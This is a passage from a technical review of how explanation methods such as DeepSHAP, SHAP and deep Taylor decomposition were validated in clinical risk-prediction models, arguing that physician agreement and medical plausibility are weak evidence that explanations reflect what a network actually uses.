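In *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2023), Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with physicians, using Taiwanese insurance records of 168,693 people who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. A network predicted death within 30 days from records that included diagnosis codes, with an AUC of 0.711 over all clinical records and 0.808 after a cardiac arrest.

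Eight physicians read the records of 402 of these patients and rated the chance of death on a four-point scale, with two physicians rating each visit. They did not know the outcomes or the model's performance. Chi and colleagues then calculated each diagnosis's importance as its frequency in the records rated most dangerous minus its frequency in those rated least dangerous. For DeepSHAP, they made the same calculation by comparing records with a SHAP value of at least 0.25 to records with a value of at most 0.10.

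| Diagnosis | Importance, physicians | Importance, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| acute respiratory failure | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| pneumonia | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| sepsis | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| shock | 19.8% | 32.3% |
| acute kidney injury | 9.4% | 13.9% |

DeepSHAP and the physicians had the same top five diagnoses, but with pneumonia and sepsis in reverse order. Only one of the physicians' next five diagnoses was in DeepSHAP's top ten. DeepSHAP ranked urinary tract infection 6th, while the physicians ranked it 365th. Chi and colleagues think the infection skewed the analysis because it often occurred with pneumonia, respiratory failure or sepsis.

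The importance measure alone could have produced this result. It compares how often a diagnosis appears in high-scoring and low-scoring records, and does not use the size of the score the diagnosis received. Urinary tract infection could therefore look important because it often appeared beside respiratory failure, even if DeepSHAP gave it a score of zero in every record. It was present in 16.5 percent of the high-scoring records and 10.6 percent of the low-scoring ones, and its importance value is the difference between those percentages.

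The physicians estimated each patient's risk, and the formula turned those estimates into a ranking, so they did not judge individual diagnoses either. The study therefore shows mainly that the network and the physicians assigned high risk to the same kinds of patients. It hardly tests whether DeepSHAP divided the credit among the diagnoses correctly.

### An early-warning system explained with DTD

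*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes the most prominent clinical system that uses DTD. The data covered 163,050 hospital admissions of 66,288 adults in four Danish municipalities. Separate models predicted sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury from hourly averages of 27 laboratory values and six vital signs over 24 hours.

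The model was a temporal convolutional network, in which each neuron combines values from a few earlier points in time. It had three blocks of convolutional layers, followed by an average over time and a final fully connected layer. Its AUC for sepsis was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier.

Lauritsen and colleagues followed DTD's theory more closely in several respects than the stroke study did. Their network had ReLU activations and no biases, and they used the w² rule for the inputs and the z+ rule for the other layers. For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76.2 percent, the highest scores went to a fast breathing rate, a fast pulse and a low level of the blood protein albumin. Across all patients with kidney injury, high creatinine and a low filtration rate stood out.

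Emergency physicians judged the quality of the explanations by eye. The paper reports no score for their judgments, no comparison with another explanation method and no test of whether the explanations changed with the network's weights. The last test would have been useful because this network is about as deep as the smallest one in which Sixt and colleagues found that z+ scores were almost independent of the later layers.

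The physicians' approval was also not independent of the model, because the engineers repeatedly discussed results with emergency clinicians during development to ensure that the models learned at least some established medical relationships. Physicians are likely to approve of a model's explanations if the model was adjusted until those explanations looked right. The kidney result was close to guaranteed, since the study defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine.

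The global rankings included only patients who had the illness, so they cannot show what caused false alarms. False alarms would have been common a day before onset, when the area under the precision-recall curve for sepsis was only 0.08. This area is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds.

### Matching explanations to recorded alarms

Brankovic and colleagues judged the scores against recorded events rather than opinion. In their deterioration data, the hospital's system logged which vital sign triggered each alert. They checked how often the top-scoring feature for a correctly predicted patient came from that vital sign. The last column is calculated from the other two.

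| Explanation | Matches, all patients | Administrative column ranked first | Matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, network | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| DTD, network | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |
| SHAP, trees | 48% | 37% | 76% |

DTD matched slightly more often than SHAP on the same network, but only because it rarely ranked an administrative column, such as length of stay, first, and such a column can never match a trigger. If the network did rely on length of stay for some patients, SHAP's ranking was correct for them, but the test still counted that ranking as a mistake.

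The triggers that Brankovic and colleagues call the true causes are causes of the alerts, not of the predictions, which the network made up to eight hours earlier. The network could have predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising pulse, and an accurate explanation would then name the pulse rather than blood pressure. It would also help to know how often a fixed guess, such as the most common trigger, would have matched.

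### Whether explanations change clinicians' decisions

Several recent studies asked clinicians what they thought of SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff liked it, often because the scores agreed with their experience. One clinician was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, ranked highest, as they would have guessed. Another did not know what a SHAP value was. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6. The researchers say these ratings should not count as evidence of clinical benefit. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) asked ten clinicians about SHAP and two alternatives. These studies measured acceptance and do not show that the scores were correct or improved a decision.

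Whether people accept an explanation also depends on how it is presented. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted a simple occlusion method more than SHAP, but much of this was a preference for text over charts.

Experiments on how clinicians make decisions with AI advice have given mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians did substantially worse when the AI's advice was wrong, and often could not tell wrong advice from right. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

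Much of the work on accuracy concerns images, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP on tabular patient data. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also from 2026, counted 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, 23 of which reported better diagnostic performance. Some of these compared clinicians with and without the whole AI system. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI assistance that included explanations, but the predictions alone might have produced the same gain.

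In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and people without clinical training diagnosed skin lesions from images, using either an AI prediction alone or one accompanied by an explanation (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Explanations written by a language model raised confidence even when the model was wrong. In an earlier trial, described in Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, hospital clinicians in 13 American states reviewed nine patient cases, and image explanations did not help them recognize a biased model.

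### Why medical plausibility is weak evidence

Agreement with medical knowledge supports an explanation method only if a bad method would have been less likely to agree. For well-known risk factors, a bad method may agree almost as often as a good one. Suppose an accurate method ranks an accepted risk factor first for 90 percent of patients, and a method that merely follows large activations does so for 80 percent. If a method is initially equally likely to be either kind, seeing it rank the risk factor first for one patient raises the probability that it is accurate from 50 to only 53 percent.

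A score can look clinically plausible even when it misrepresents the model. An earlier section described a network whose output always equals x₁, but for which the z+ rule can give most of the credit to x₂. Suppose x₁ is the number of vital signs that nurses recorded and x₂ is a measure of breathing difficulty. A physician would probably approve of an explanation that gives most of the credit to breathing difficulty, even though it has no effect on this network's output.

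An accurate explanation can also look implausible. In the asthma case, a physician who rejected the explanation because it looked absurd would have missed the warning about the model. Chi and colleagues suggest that urinary tract infection misled their analysis, which would explain their surprising result, but they also say that their method can find vital diagnoses that clinical judgment misses. The physicians' ranking alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

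In Brankovic and colleagues' network for predicting patient deterioration, SHAP's top feature was oxygen saturation and DTD's was the number of recorded vital signs. Oxygen saturation is a more natural medical reason, but nurses measure more often when they are worried, so the count could be a good predictor too. Asking a physician which list looks better would not reveal what the network uses. An analyst could learn more by changing only the count in patients' records and seeing how much the predicted risk changes.
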